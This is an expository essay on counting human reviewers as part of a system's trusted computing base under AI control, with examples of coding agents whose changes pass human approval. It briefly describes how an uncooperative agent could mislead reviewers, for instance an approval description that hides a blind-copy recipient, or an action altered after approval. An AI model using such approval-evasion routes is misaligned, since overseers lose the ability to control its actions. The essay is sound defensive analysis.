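# The Human Overseer as Part of the Trusted Computing Base in AI Control

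## Trusted computing bases and human oversight of AI

In computer security, a system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for military computers shared by people with different security clearances, and they applied it to hardware and software. People now help to keep AI systems safe by approving actions, reading logs, writing rules and setting thresholds. A safety guarantee that depends on their judgment can fail when the judgment is wrong, just as it can fail because of a bug. Counting these overseers as part of the trusted computing base is a way to find out which judgments a guarantee depends on and how far those judgments can be relied on. Few authors list a human among the trusted parts of a system, and there is no settled literature, so most of the evidence comes from related fields.

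A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to complete a programming task. Many such agents pause before a risky command, show it to the user and wait for approval or refusal. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that no destructive command runs. The software must then pause for every command that could do damage, including commands inside a script the agent wrote earlier, and the command it displays must be the one the computer runs. The agent must be unable to edit the list of commands that need approval, and whoever wrote the list must have anticipated the dangerous ones. The user must also recognise a destructive command on sight, even on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, and researchers can measure how reliably users do this. If all these conditions hold, the guarantee holds whatever commands the language model produces.

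### What the term means

The term "trusted computing base" was in print by 1979, although reference works often trace it to Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), which put the phrase in quotation marks, as one already in circulation. An earlier use may yet be found. Nibaldi's *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, a report of 25 October 1979 for the US Department of Defense's Computer Security Initiative, described a way to build an operating system: identify every function that bears on protection, separate those functions from the rest, and isolate them against tampering. It called the result a "Trusted Computing Base". Five weeks later, in November, Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) formally defined the term as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". The specification covered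 only hardware and software, and left administrative, physical and personnel measures to other documents.

Rushby's version combined a security kernel with its trusted processes. A security kernel is a core of the operating system that checks every access to data. A trusted process is a program with permission to break the kernel's rules. Designers needed such programs for tasks like managing the queue for a shared printer. The queueing program must read documents at every level of classification, so it runs at the highest level. It must also delete them after printing, but the kernel prevents a program running at a high level from altering files at a lower one, because doing so could leak secrets to the lower level. The designers therefore exempt the queueing program, so security depends on that program as well as on the kernel. Rushby objected that nobody had worked out what one would have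 to prove about the two together.

An approval prompt has much the same structure, in that a rule stops the command and a person can lift the rule. In the ACCAT Guard, one of Rushby's examples, a human officer decided which messages could pass from a highly classified system to a less classified one.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on" and distinguishes it from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. Deciding whether to grant a request may involve searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can then check that the evidence justifies access. Only that algorithm and the relevant encryption mechanism and keys need to be in the base. If untrusted parts fail, the system may refuse access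 that it should have granted, but it must never grant access that it should have refused. The paper calls a system with this property "fail-secure". By that standard, a coding agent whose model produces only nonsense can waste its user's time without breaking the security guarantee.

### Policy, and the reference monitor

The US Department of Defense (1985) made the concept official in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard nicknamed the "Orange Book" that graded computer systems by how much they could be trusted. The standard defined the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy.

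A security policy specifies what a system must prevent or permit, and a system is secure only in relation to a policy. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares security with legality, which is not absolute either, since the same action can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States. The boundary of the trusted base therefore depends on the policy. To stop unauthorised people from reading data, one can rely on a well-isolated part of the operating system. Nibaldi's October report describes the extreme case of a policy that rules out denial of service in general, meaning any event that keeps users from the service they are entitled to. Under that policy the entire system, including applications, must always operate correctly, so in effect everything is in the base.

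For the coding agent, whether the user is part of the trusted computing base depends on how the guarantee is worded. The operating system can enforce the policy "no command changes a file outside the project folder" by itself, and the only human judgment needed is the choice of folder. It can't enforce "no destructive command runs" by itself, because whether a deletion is destructive depends on whether anyone still wanted the file. No access rule contains that information, so somebody has to supply it, either in advance or when prompted. A company that finds its reviewers unreliable can therefore switch to a policy that requires less from them, though the agent will then be allowed to do less.

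The mechanism that enforces a policy on access is an implementation of a reference monitor, an abstract guard that stands between every program and everything the program might touch. The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's company, and the Department of Defense took over its three requirements:

- The mechanism must always be invoked. A guard on the front door is no use if there is a back door.
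- It must be tamper-proof. (In a passage on design documents, the 1985 edition softened the word to "tamper resistant".)
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing, "the completeness of which can be assured".

Security engineers try to keep the trusted base small because the more code it contains, the harder it is to justify confidence that it works under all circumstances. Nibaldi therefore advised designers to exclude from it any operation not strictly related to security. The Department of Defense recognised that many real systems could not comply, particularly those that had security added late, since their trusted base extends over much of the system. Evaluators could judge such systems only by test results, and no test of anything so complex is exhaustive, so these systems had to go into the lower grades.

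A human reviewer is in the same position as those systems, or a worse one. Engineers can make a prompt appear every time and protect the record of the answer, but they cannot inspect a person's judgment line by line. They can test the reviewer on sample cases and count the errors, which gives statistical evidence. A guarantee with a person in its trusted computing base should therefore be expressed as a failure rate under stated conditions, rather than as a claim that failure will never occur.

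### Trusted and trustworthy

In this vocabulary, a part is trusted if the guarantee depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it works. The National Research Council used "trusted" for a system that people believe to be secure, whether or not they are right. Lampson and colleagues acknowledged that their theory covered the security of everything except the encrypted channels and each machine's hardware and local operating system, all of which they assumed to be trusted.

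The distinction between trusted and trustworthy is easy to overlook when the trusted component is a person. The statement "a human approves every action" means that the system relies on the reviewer, but it isn't evidence of safety, because it is true whether the reviewer is excellent or approves everything without checking.

### The administrators in the Orange Book

The Orange Book limited the trusted base to machinery, but the guarantee also depended on people. According to its glossary, a trusted base's ability to enforce the policy depends solely on its mechanisms and on "the correct input by system administrative personnel of parameters", such as a user's clearance. This covers input from administrators but not from ordinary users. The clause is probably older than the 1985 edition, because a list of changes from the 1983 text, *DoD Standard 5200.28*, marks the sentence before it as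 new but not the clause itself.

A clearance records a judgment, made by people outside the computer, that someone can be trusted with certain secrets. If an administrator enters "Top Secret" for a person who should have "Confidential", that person can read files they shouldn't see even when every mechanism works correctly. The Department of Defense tried to contain this dependence on human judgment. In the higher grades, it required administrators to take a distinct, recorded action before using their security powers, and let them do little else while using them. A companion guide, *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, warns that improper use of administrative functions would compromise the trusted computing base.

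Formally, then, the administrators were outside the base, even though the guarantee depended on them. A wider definition avoids this by including in the trusted base every part of a system whose failure could break its security guarantee. Gribble (2001) used a similar definition in a university lecture, counting people ("wetware") along with hardware and software. Under this definition, whoever writes the coding agent's list of risky commands is in the base for the same reason as the administrator who enters clearances. So is the user who answers the prompt, in effect entering one parameter per command. The 1985 clause does not quite cover that user, since its administrators set values in advance and did not rule on individual actions.

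### AI control and scalable oversight

AI control refers to safety measures meant to hold even if the AI system is working against them. This outlook is old in security. Nibaldi started by assuming that malicious users or their programs may try to access information they have no right to, and AI control puts the model in the place of the malicious program. This is a design precaution and doesn't imply that a given model has been found to be hostile. The model is then outside the trusted base, while whatever restricts or checks it, including people, is inside. It is unsettled how far this can work. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of ways to supervise AI systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) say it is far from clear that the most advanced systems can ever be robustly controlled, and they cite other researchers who think it impossible in principle.

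A control evaluation tests whether such measures hold, on the assumption that the model is uncooperative. Among older practices, it most resembles penetration testing, in which testers try to get around a system's defences. The Department of Defense allowed these testers source code, manuals and circuit diagrams, and restricted them no more than ordinary users, presumably because a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand an ignorant one. The result of a control evaluation applies only to the arrangement that the evaluators tested. If they replaced the human reviewer with an ideal judge or an assumed error rate, the guarantee still depends on the real reviewer's accuracy, which somebody has to check separately.

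Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, for instance by having a second model point out possible mistakes. People clearly need such help with software. Manheim and Homewood argue that humans cannot meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to a complex program in real time, because even the program's own developers often do not understand what a change will do. They also distinguish two reasons why a reviewer misses an error. The first is ordinary fallibility, which further review helps to correct. The second is that the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to see this kind of error at all, in which case further review by people who also lack it does not help. Scalable oversight mainly tries to address this lack of understanding.

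Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper largely to distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that are used loosely in this field. In their usage, control operates at the level of the working system, before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or reviews past events, often to detect and remedy failures or to create incentives against future ones. It can help prevent failures only if some control exists to act on what the overseers find. On these definitions, a coding agent's approval prompt is mostly control, and a weekly review of its logs is oversight. Control evaluations probably count as oversight, since Manheim and Homewood put adversarial testing in that category, even though researchers classify these evaluations as "AI control".

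Manheim and Homewood admit that their classification is not always clear-cut. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe it as a machine plus a separate overseer, or as one system that includes a human, and the choice affects how they document and run it. But if the guarantee is that no defective product leaves the factory, it depends on the inspector under either description, so the choice does not change the trusted base. "Overseer" can therefore refer here to anyone whose judgment a guarantee depends on, however Manheim and Homewood would classify that person's role.

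They point out that control needs either a prior definition of what is allowed or a human judgment about it in real time. Both depend on human judgment, since somebody has to write the definition. If a coding agent relies on a fixed list of permitted commands instead of an approval prompt, the user is no longer part of the trusted base, and the system depends more on the author of the list.

For any AI system that people are supposed to keep safe, this raises the questions of which human judgments are in its trusted base, including those made months earlier in a settings file, and what AI tools add to the base once people rely on them to do the judging. A model that explains a command to the user might resemble the untrusted servers in Lampson and colleagues' design, which gather evidence for a simple check to confirm. If the user believes the explanation without such a check, the guarantee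 depends on that model too.

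## The human judgments a safety guarantee depends on

An analyst can find the people a guarantee depends on by listing premises that together imply it and asking whose mistake would make each one false. The answer is usually a person, or a component that someone configured. Relying on either adds more premises, and the analyst asks the same question about those. The process stops at bare assumptions, premises that nobody intends to support with evidence.

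In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor (2008) similarly has designers of secure systems start by identifying every place where the system relies on people for something critical to security. The designers then automate what they can, work out how people might fail at the rest, look for ways to prevent those failures, and repeat the process if people still fail too often. Cranor suggests finding these places by listing where people interact with the system. This finds a user who has to answer a warning, but it could easily miss someone who wrote a definition and has never opened the software. A search that starts from the guarantee also finds that person.

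### Merging an agent's changes

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its payment software. The agent proposes changes, which merge into the main copy of the code only after review. A scanning program first scores each change for risk. Low-scoring changes go to any available developer, and high-scoring changes go to a security specialist. Every week an auditor rereads a random sample of merged changes, and an on-call engineer responds to alarms from the live software and can undo a change.

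The company wants to guarantee that none of the agent's harmful changes will merge this quarter. That follows if five things are true:

1. The written policy counts as harmful every kind of change the company wants to keep out.
2. The repository merges nothing without a reviewer's approval.
3. The scanner sends every harmful change to a reviewer competent to recognise it.
4. The screen shows the reviewer the change that will actually merge.
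5. A competent reviewer who receives a harmful change rejects it.

All of these premises depend on people, though only the last is obviously about a person. The repository's rule depends on the administrator who switched it on and can presumably switch it off. The scanner sends changes to one reviewer or another according to a threshold, which somebody chose by testing the scanner on old changes that other people had labelled harmful or harmless. The labellers worked from the policy, so this premise also depends on the policy's author. The review screen depends on its designers, and the reviewers depend on a manager who chose them, told them what to look for and decided how many changes they should get through in a day. The policy's author relied on someone's account of what the company wants to keep out. The questioning ends at about this point, with the bare assumption that the directors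 want to protect their customers' money. Most companies also assume, without checking, that the processor works correctly.

The list omits the auditor and the engineer on call because they see a change only after it has merged, when nothing they do can make the guarantee true. They would be in the trusted computing base of a different guarantee, such as one that no harmful change stays live for more than a day. The auditor also matters once the company attaches a failure rate to the original guarantee, because that rate comes from the audits.

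### How the doubts add up

Let p₁ be the probability that the first premise is false, p₂ the probability that the second is, and so on. If the premises really do imply the guarantee, it can fail only when at least one of them is false, so

P(guarantee fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The sum counts a case twice when two premises fail together, so it may overstate the risk but cannot understate it. If each of five premises has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%. If they fail independently, it is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), and if they always fail together, it is 1%. The bound holds however the failures are related, which is useful because a company will rarely know how its mistakes are related.

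*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses the same rule for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It describes the rule as sound, though often highly conservative. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound for a similar reason. It presents a method for enforcing security policies on agents when some of a policy's tests, such as a detector for personal information, can fail. The method computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit holds however the failures are correlated.

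Small doubts about the parts of a safety argument add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect for a seven-component fragment of an argument that a model could not help anyone much with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgments about uncertain future events. This result applies to arguments in which every component must hold. They thought that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

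The figures must also cover the same period as the guarantee. A reviewer who misses 1% of harmful changes does not necessarily keep the risk for the whole quarter at 1%. If 50 harmful changes arrive in that time, the chance that at least one gets past is about 39.5% if the misses are independent, and can be as high as 50% if they are not. A company in this position might do better to promise less. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability inside a claim from confidence in the claim, and point out that a developer can choose between a very strong claim held with lower confidence and a weaker one held with more. For example, a good but fallible reviewer could support the claim that "at most 2% of harmful changes will merge".

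The bound doesn't cover premises that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't help find the individual probabilities. The company can estimate how often reviewers err by giving them test cases, but it has no comparable count of wrong policies, so "a 1% chance that the policy is wrong" is one more human judgment. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on such doubts, although the attempt improved the argument.

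### Writing the policy

A gap in the policy lets through every change that falls into it until the gap is fixed. Suppose the payment company's policy omits changes that write customers' card details to a log file. A reviewer who follows the policy approves them, and the auditor, who rereads them under the same policy, agrees. No alarm goes off, since the software is working as coded. The company will probably learn of the mistake from somebody outside the process, such as a customer or someone who has stolen the card details.

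Little research examines this kind of error in coding agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed a correct policy from a trustworthy author, and that no paper studied what happens when the policy is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise describes the guarantees of recent enforcement systems as strong but "conditioned on the correctness of the supplied policy". Part of the difficulty, according to the paper, is that a formal policy usually needs a fixed vocabulary of actions, while agents combine tools as they go.

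Rashidi thinks that errors by policy authors are plausibly at least as large a source of risk as failures of enforcement. The main evidence is a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had posted on GitHub. An automated search found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of workaround. This is limited evidence for the conclusion, because the fault may lie in the idea of listing forbidden commands rather than in the people who wrote the lists. But policy authors also have to make decisions that no list of commands covers, such as whether an unrequested change to payment code counts as harmful. Rashidi cites a measurement of how often the coding agent Claude Code did harmless things that nobody had asked for, which rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt.

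*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) directly measures the errors people make when writing rules for access control, an older field with better data. It used five public policies that govern who may do what with an organisation's data. One of the two authors read the prose version of each policy and wrote rules of the form "always refuse this" for a small trusted program to enforce. Of 23 rules that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, 16 were wrong because they refused requests the full policy allowed. Three language models did about as badly at the same job, with 63 of 109 rules wrong.

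Most of these mistakes arose because a sentence like "only managers may edit" is true within its own section, but another section may give the same permission to someone else. In 97% of wrongful refusals, a rule other than the one being transcribed allowed the request. If the rules had gone live unchecked, they would have withheld between 16% and 78% of what the policies grant. Proving the enforcement program correct would not have revealed these mistakes, because the program would have correctly enforced the wrong rules.

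Wrongful refusals at least get noticed, because people complain about them, but nobody complains about a rule that fails to refuse. Twelve of the rules in the study matched no request, so they protected nothing, and they passed the check for wrongful refusals because they never refused anyone. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati could find these problems because they had a complete, machine-readable policy to compare the rules with, whereas the payment company has no complete definition of what it means by "harmful".

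It may not even be clear who writes the policy. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents whose guarantees assume a correct policy, but it leaves open the question "Who writes an agent's capability boundary?" *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives a partial answer from a survey of papers and products. End users write the policy as plain-language instructions in the policy layers of four production systems, but in none of the 13 academic papers. In four of the papers, a language model drafts the policy for a person to review, which none of the products do. Researchers have mostly studied policy authors other than the people who write policies in practice.

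### Labelling the reference cases

The labellers turn the policy into examples. One careless label among a thousand hardly matters, but a consistent misreading of the policy is serious because it also corrupts the test meant to detect it.

Suppose the company keeps 1,000 old changes as reference cases, and 200 of them are really harmful. The labellers mark 20 of those 200 as harmless because the policy doesn't mention log files. The company then tests its reviewers on the set. The reviewers have read the same policy, so they approve those 20 changes, and they also miss 9 of the other 180. The test gives a miss rate (the share of harmful items that a reviewer lets through) of 9 in 180, or 5%, but the true rate is 29 in 200, or 14.5%. A reviewer who notices the card details and rejects all 20 changes scores worse, because the test counts those rejections as false alarms.

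The test cannot expose the mistake because the labels are its only standard of right and wrong. The company also uses the labels to set the scanner's threshold, and perhaps to train new reviewers, so the stages share the mistake and agree with one another. A second team of labellers might make the same mistake. For 15 of the restrictions in the access-control study, every person and model that tried to write a formal rule got it wrong, because they were all reading the same misleading prose.

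*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for deciding what tools an agent may use, concedes that labelled test cases cannot show that its rules are complete. It recommends testing with scenarios from independent authors. For the payment company, these would be people who have not read the policy and who base their scenarios on what could hurt a customer. Incidents can also correct the labels, since a change that did damage was harmful regardless of its label.

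### Setting thresholds and review budgets

If the scanner's threshold is too high, it sends a whole class of risky changes to developers who aren't equipped to judge them. Later steps have a fair chance of revealing the error. If the auditor samples changes that got only a quick review, harmful ones will start to turn up, provided the auditor can recognise them.

The review budget is a less obvious security decision. If the agent proposes 300 changes a day and the reviewers have 18 hours between them, each change gets 3.6 minutes on average. Whoever approves the number of reviewers therefore also decides how carefully the company reads its payment code. Too small a budget makes every approval slightly less reliable without producing a single bad decision that would reveal the problem, though someone could detect it from the times between approvals.

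The agents' speed puts pressure on this budget. In *Faramesh*, a design for controlling what agents execute, Fatmi (2026) observes that agents propose actions at machine speed while manual approvals and audits run at human speed, so people cannot step in on every action. One response is to stop asking people for approval. Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

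### Approving, auditing and answering alarms

A wrong approval normally lets in one harmful change, which the audit or an alarm may reveal afterwards. A wrong rejection wastes work but doesn't break the guarantee. Individually, these are the least dangerous errors in the process, although reviewers have far more opportunities to make them than policy authors do. The exception is approving a bad change to the safeguards themselves, such as the scanner's settings or the repository's merge rule. That makes other premises on the list false and weakens the checks on every later change.

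When an auditor misses a harmful change, that change has already been merged, but the error makes the company underestimate its failures, and it may then give reviewers less time next quarter. Even an auditor who makes no errors can miss harmful changes outside the sample. If ten harmful changes merged during the quarter and the auditor rereads 5% of all merged changes, there is only about a 40% chance that the sample contains any of the ten. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence about rare events. A second audit of the same sample could catch the first auditor's mistakes, but it would still miss harmful changes outside the sample.

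When the engineer on call dismisses a real alarm, a harmful change stays live and everyone still believes the approval was sound. A repeat alarm may correct the mistake, unless the engineer has silenced it. Research has neglected this stage. Most of the mechanisms in Rashidi's survey are gates that act before or during an agent's action, and only one of the 39 papers proposed a mechanism that acts afterwards.

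### Choosing reviewers, and what the guarantee assumes of them

A manager who appoints the wrong reviewer, or gives the right one bad instructions, makes an error that affects every decision the reviewer makes. For example, a reviewer told not to hold up a release over trivia can easily take this to mean never holding one up. An audit may reveal the pattern, but not if the manager has given the auditor the same instructions. Instructions may also come from people further from the reviewer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps the flow of information around an overseer in preparation for threat modelling, a systematic search for ways an attacker could interfere. Its diagram shows superiors sending the overseer instructions and an external advisory board sending guidelines, so mistakes by either group matter too.

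What must be true of the reviewer for the guarantee to hold? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight, on the view that its main purpose is to reduce risk. They set four conditions, which they regard as jointly necessary and sufficient:

- The overseer has enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"). A reviewer must understand what a change does, what could go wrong and what will happen if they reject it.
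- The overseer has the power to make a relevant difference ("causal power"). Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The right to reject a change is a pseudo-option if the release manager merges it anyway.
- The overseer has self-control, meaning that they can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ditz and colleagues add threats from another person.
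- The overseer has fitting intentions, and so wants to reduce the risk. A developer who reviews changes and also has to ship them on time has a reason to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues summarise this as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because they hold that someone with knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome.

In the merge-review example, the premise that reviewers are competent rests on these four further premises, and most of them depend on other people. A reviewer's knowledge depends partly on whoever designed the screen, their power on the administrator, and their self-control on whoever set the workload. Improving one condition can damage another. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but also that someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. Intentions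 are the hardest condition to engineer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on design workshops and research into what makes jobs satisfying. It accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

The conditions do not provide a probability for the sum. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and decline to say how much is enough. A reviewer can understand the code, have the authority to block it, be alert and motivated, and still miss the bug. A company can use the conditions to rule out reviewers who have no chance of succeeding, but it needs a measured miss rate for the others.

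### How published agent systems draw the boundary

Some designers of agent systems now publish a list of the components they trust, and one such list includes a person. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer between an agent and the computer it works on. Its trusted base contains the operating system, storage and other software, as well as "the Human operator when an approval or release is accepted". A release here is permission to send particular sensitive data to a particular recipient. The base also includes administrators with direct access to the database.

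The operator is trusted only in that role. Zhang assumes that an attacker may control many of the texts a model reads, including people's free-text answers, so the operator's typed remarks get no special trust. The design also limits the damage a mistaken approval can do. An action needs approval from a person or from fixed rules. Even then, it can proceed only if the agent already has the right to use the resource and the action fits any limits on the task and the remaining budget. For destructive operations on a code repository, approval is mandatory, and each approval can be used only once.

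In Zhang's safety tests, 33 scripted tasks produced 119 effects, none of them unauthorised. This is evidence about the software, but it doesn't show how well an operator decides what to approve.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, define the trusted base as the components whose compromise undermines a system's security. They list four: the model's weights and system prompt, the machinery that runs and confines tools, the storage and issuing of passwords and keys, and the pipeline that indexes a company's private documents. The list includes no people, yet the same survey names insiders and developers as a class of adversary and notes that their errors, as well as misuse, can bypass the external defences. By the survey's own definition, developers seem to belong in the base.

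*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also lists only software. Its five components, which include a policy engine and a log, must work without any language model. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, also lists no person, but its threat model includes the assumption that the attacker does not control the user's decisions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) splits an agent's work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The model can ask a person for wider access when one is present, but the experiment excludes this route, and the paper remarks that "humans are persuadable".

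Leaving people off the list of trusted components is sometimes correct. Fatmi guarantees that nothing executes without authorisation, and a foolish approval doesn't violate that. It was therefore reasonable for Fatmi to test how fast an approval reached 500 waiting processes (the median was 2.1 milliseconds) and not whether the approval was wise. Engineers also use such lists to decide which code to harden, for example by rewriting it in a safer programming language, and that doesn't apply to reviewers. But the payment company wants to keep harmful changes out, which is a stronger guarantee than requiring authorisation for each change. That guarantee depends on the company's reviewers, whether a designer lists them as trusted components, assumes in the threat model that they decide well, or leaves them out of the experiment.

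## What the human reviewer is shown

A reviewer at the payment company can judge every change correctly and still let a harmful one merge if the screen shows a different change from the one being merged. Whatever produces the display therefore belongs in the trusted base. Zhang's list for Agent libOS, for instance, includes the graphical interface as well as the operator.

Suppose the screen leaves out the harmful part of 5% of harmful changes. Reviewers approve all of these and miss 1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95%, and it would still be 5% if reviewers caught every harmful change they were shown in full. If the agent writes what the reviewers read, the company can't rely on the 5% figure, because an uncooperative model might mislead reviewers about every harmful change.

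*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email with a blind copy to another address, and submits a description for approval that omits the copy but is otherwise accurate. Nothing in that description gives the user a reason to refuse, however carefully they read it.

An approval can also fail when the description was accurate but the system then does something else. European rules for remote payments address this by tying the code a payer enters to the amount and payee the payer sees, so changing either makes the code invalid. Agents often lack an equivalent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions. In four of the eight where they could measure this, other code or a stored history could change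 an action after it was approved.

### Ceremonies

Engineers usually design a security protocol as a set of messages between computers. Anything a person does, such as reading a code off a phone, is "out of band", and the protocol's security proof assumes that it goes right. *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (Ellison, 2007) proposed analysing the whole arrangement, including people, screens and the way users get their keys, as a "ceremony", a name Ellison credited to Jesse Walker. According to the abstract, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony" (quoted in Shostack + Friends, 2007). A secure ceremony must also withstand attempts to trick the people in it, and some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure.

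In *Making ceremonies robust*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Hallam-Baker (2020) drew the same lesson from work on technical standards. Unless designers model the user as part of the protocol, the user becomes "a magic asterisk" that solves every security problem with information the user doesn't have. A prompt that reads "Run the migration script?" has this defect because, although the software may transmit the answer perfectly, the user can answer well only if they already know what the script contains.

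### A person, a server, a device and a dishonest computer

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls. Its main applications are online banking and internet voting.

Their model is a graph with four nodes: the person, the server, the person's computer and a trusted device, which can be as simple as a printed sheet of codes. The person, the server and the device follow the protocol, but the attacker controls the computer. Arrows between the nodes show who can send messages to whom, and none runs directly between the person and the server. The attacker can read, alter and invent messages on any arrow that touches the computer, but can only replay old messages on the others.

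The person can send, receive, compare and join messages, pick out parts of them and make up random values. They can't do cryptography, such as encrypting or signing, unaided. In the model, they have unlimited memory. This is unrealistic, but it makes the impossibility results stronger, since anything that defeats a person with a perfect memory also defeats everyone else. The protocols Basin and colleagues constructed require people to remember at most three items and the names of the parties.

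A channel is authentic if the attacker cannot change a message or its apparent sender, and confidential if the attacker cannot read it. A person can send the server an authentic message of their own choosing if and only if three conditions hold:

- There is a route from the person to the server, which may pass through the computer.
- There is a direct link between the person and the device, in at least one direction.
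- The device has at least one link coming in and at least one going out.

An authentic message from the server to the person requires the same conditions, with the route reversed. To send a secret confidentially, the person must also be able to enter it into the device, and the device must have a route to the server.

One arrangement that allows authentic messages uses a device with a small screen and no keypad, connected to the computer. The device and the bank's server share a secret key. The person then sends a payment instruction as follows:

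1. The person types "pay Anna £50" into the computer.
2. The computer passes the text to the device.
3. The device displays the text with a code that it has calculated from the text and the key.
4. The person checks that the text is right and copies the code into the computer.
5. The computer sends the text and the code to the bank.
6. The bank calculates the code for itself and pays only if the two match.

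If the computer gives the device a different payment in step 2, the person sees the wrong text and doesn't copy the code. If the computer changes the text later, the code no longer matches, and the computer can't calculate a new one without the key. The instruction is therefore authentic, but it isn't confidential, because the computer reads everything. Basin and colleagues confirmed the result with Tamarin, a program that proves security properties of protocols or finds attacks on them.

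If the person can no longer read the device's screen and shares no secret with the server at the start, no protocol can give the two an authentic channel. Everything the person sends or receives passes through the computer. The computer can therefore run a program that imitates the person, responds to the server's messages and agrees to whatever the attacker wants. The server receives the same messages it would have received from the real person, so any protocol that accepts the real person must also accept the imitation. Better encryption doesn't help, because the person needs the computer to encrypt anything.

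Basin and colleagues show that shared secrets, such as passwords, make a secure channel possible wherever a route exists, but each secret works only once because typing it reveals it to the computer. In practice, people would read these secrets off a printed sheet, which then becomes a trusted device.

A printed sheet can protect only the choices printed on it. In one internet voting system, voters receive a sheet with a random code beside each candidate and type in the code for their choice. The computer doesn't have the other codes, so it can't change the vote. But the sheet has no incoming link, so it can't authenticate a message that someone composes later.

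### People who make mistakes

The person in the 2015 model always follows the protocol. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) drops that assumption and counts any departure from the protocol as an error, whatever its cause. Its model starts with an "untrained" person, who may do anything, including whatever the attacker asks. It then adds simple rules that the person always follows, such as entering a password only on a particular device, or comparing any message they read with the one they meant to send. An alternative is to start with an expert and add particular slips, such as skipping a check.

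They applied the model to six phone-based login protocols and checked whether each could also confirm individual messages, such as payment instructions. The attacker controlled the computer throughout. The table shows how four ways of confirming a message fared.

| How the person confirms a message | Person who never errs | Person who compares what they read | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|---|
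| The device shows the message and the person presses OK | Secure | Not secure | Not secure |
| The device shows the message with a fresh code, and the person enters the code | Secure | Secure | Not secure |
| The person enters the message on the device, which signs it | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| The device compares background noise to check that it is near the computer | Not secure | Not secure | Not secure |

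The OK button fails because a person can press it without reading the message, even if they compare every message they do read. With a code, the person has to look at the screen to continue, but an untrained person may copy the code and ignore the message beside it. A person who enters the message on the device doesn't have to compare anything, because the device signs only what they entered. The background-noise method fails even for a perfect user, because its links don't meet the conditions from the 2015 paper.

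An earlier comparison had rated Cronto, which uses a code, and Phoolproof, which has the device sign, as equally secure. The model of human error distinguished between them, but it gives only yes-or-no answers and doesn't estimate how often people skip a check. Basin and colleagues also acknowledge that most people don't fit neatly into any of their types.

### From payments to AI review

These results can be applied to AI review by analogy. The reviewer corresponds to the person, and the service that carries out the action, such as the code repository, corresponds to the server. The dishonest computer corresponds to everything the agent can influence, including the chat window where it asks for approval. The trusted device is anything that can show the reviewer an action without the agent's involvement. Authenticity matters more than confidentiality here, because letting the agent read an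 approval usually does little harm as long as it can't forge one.

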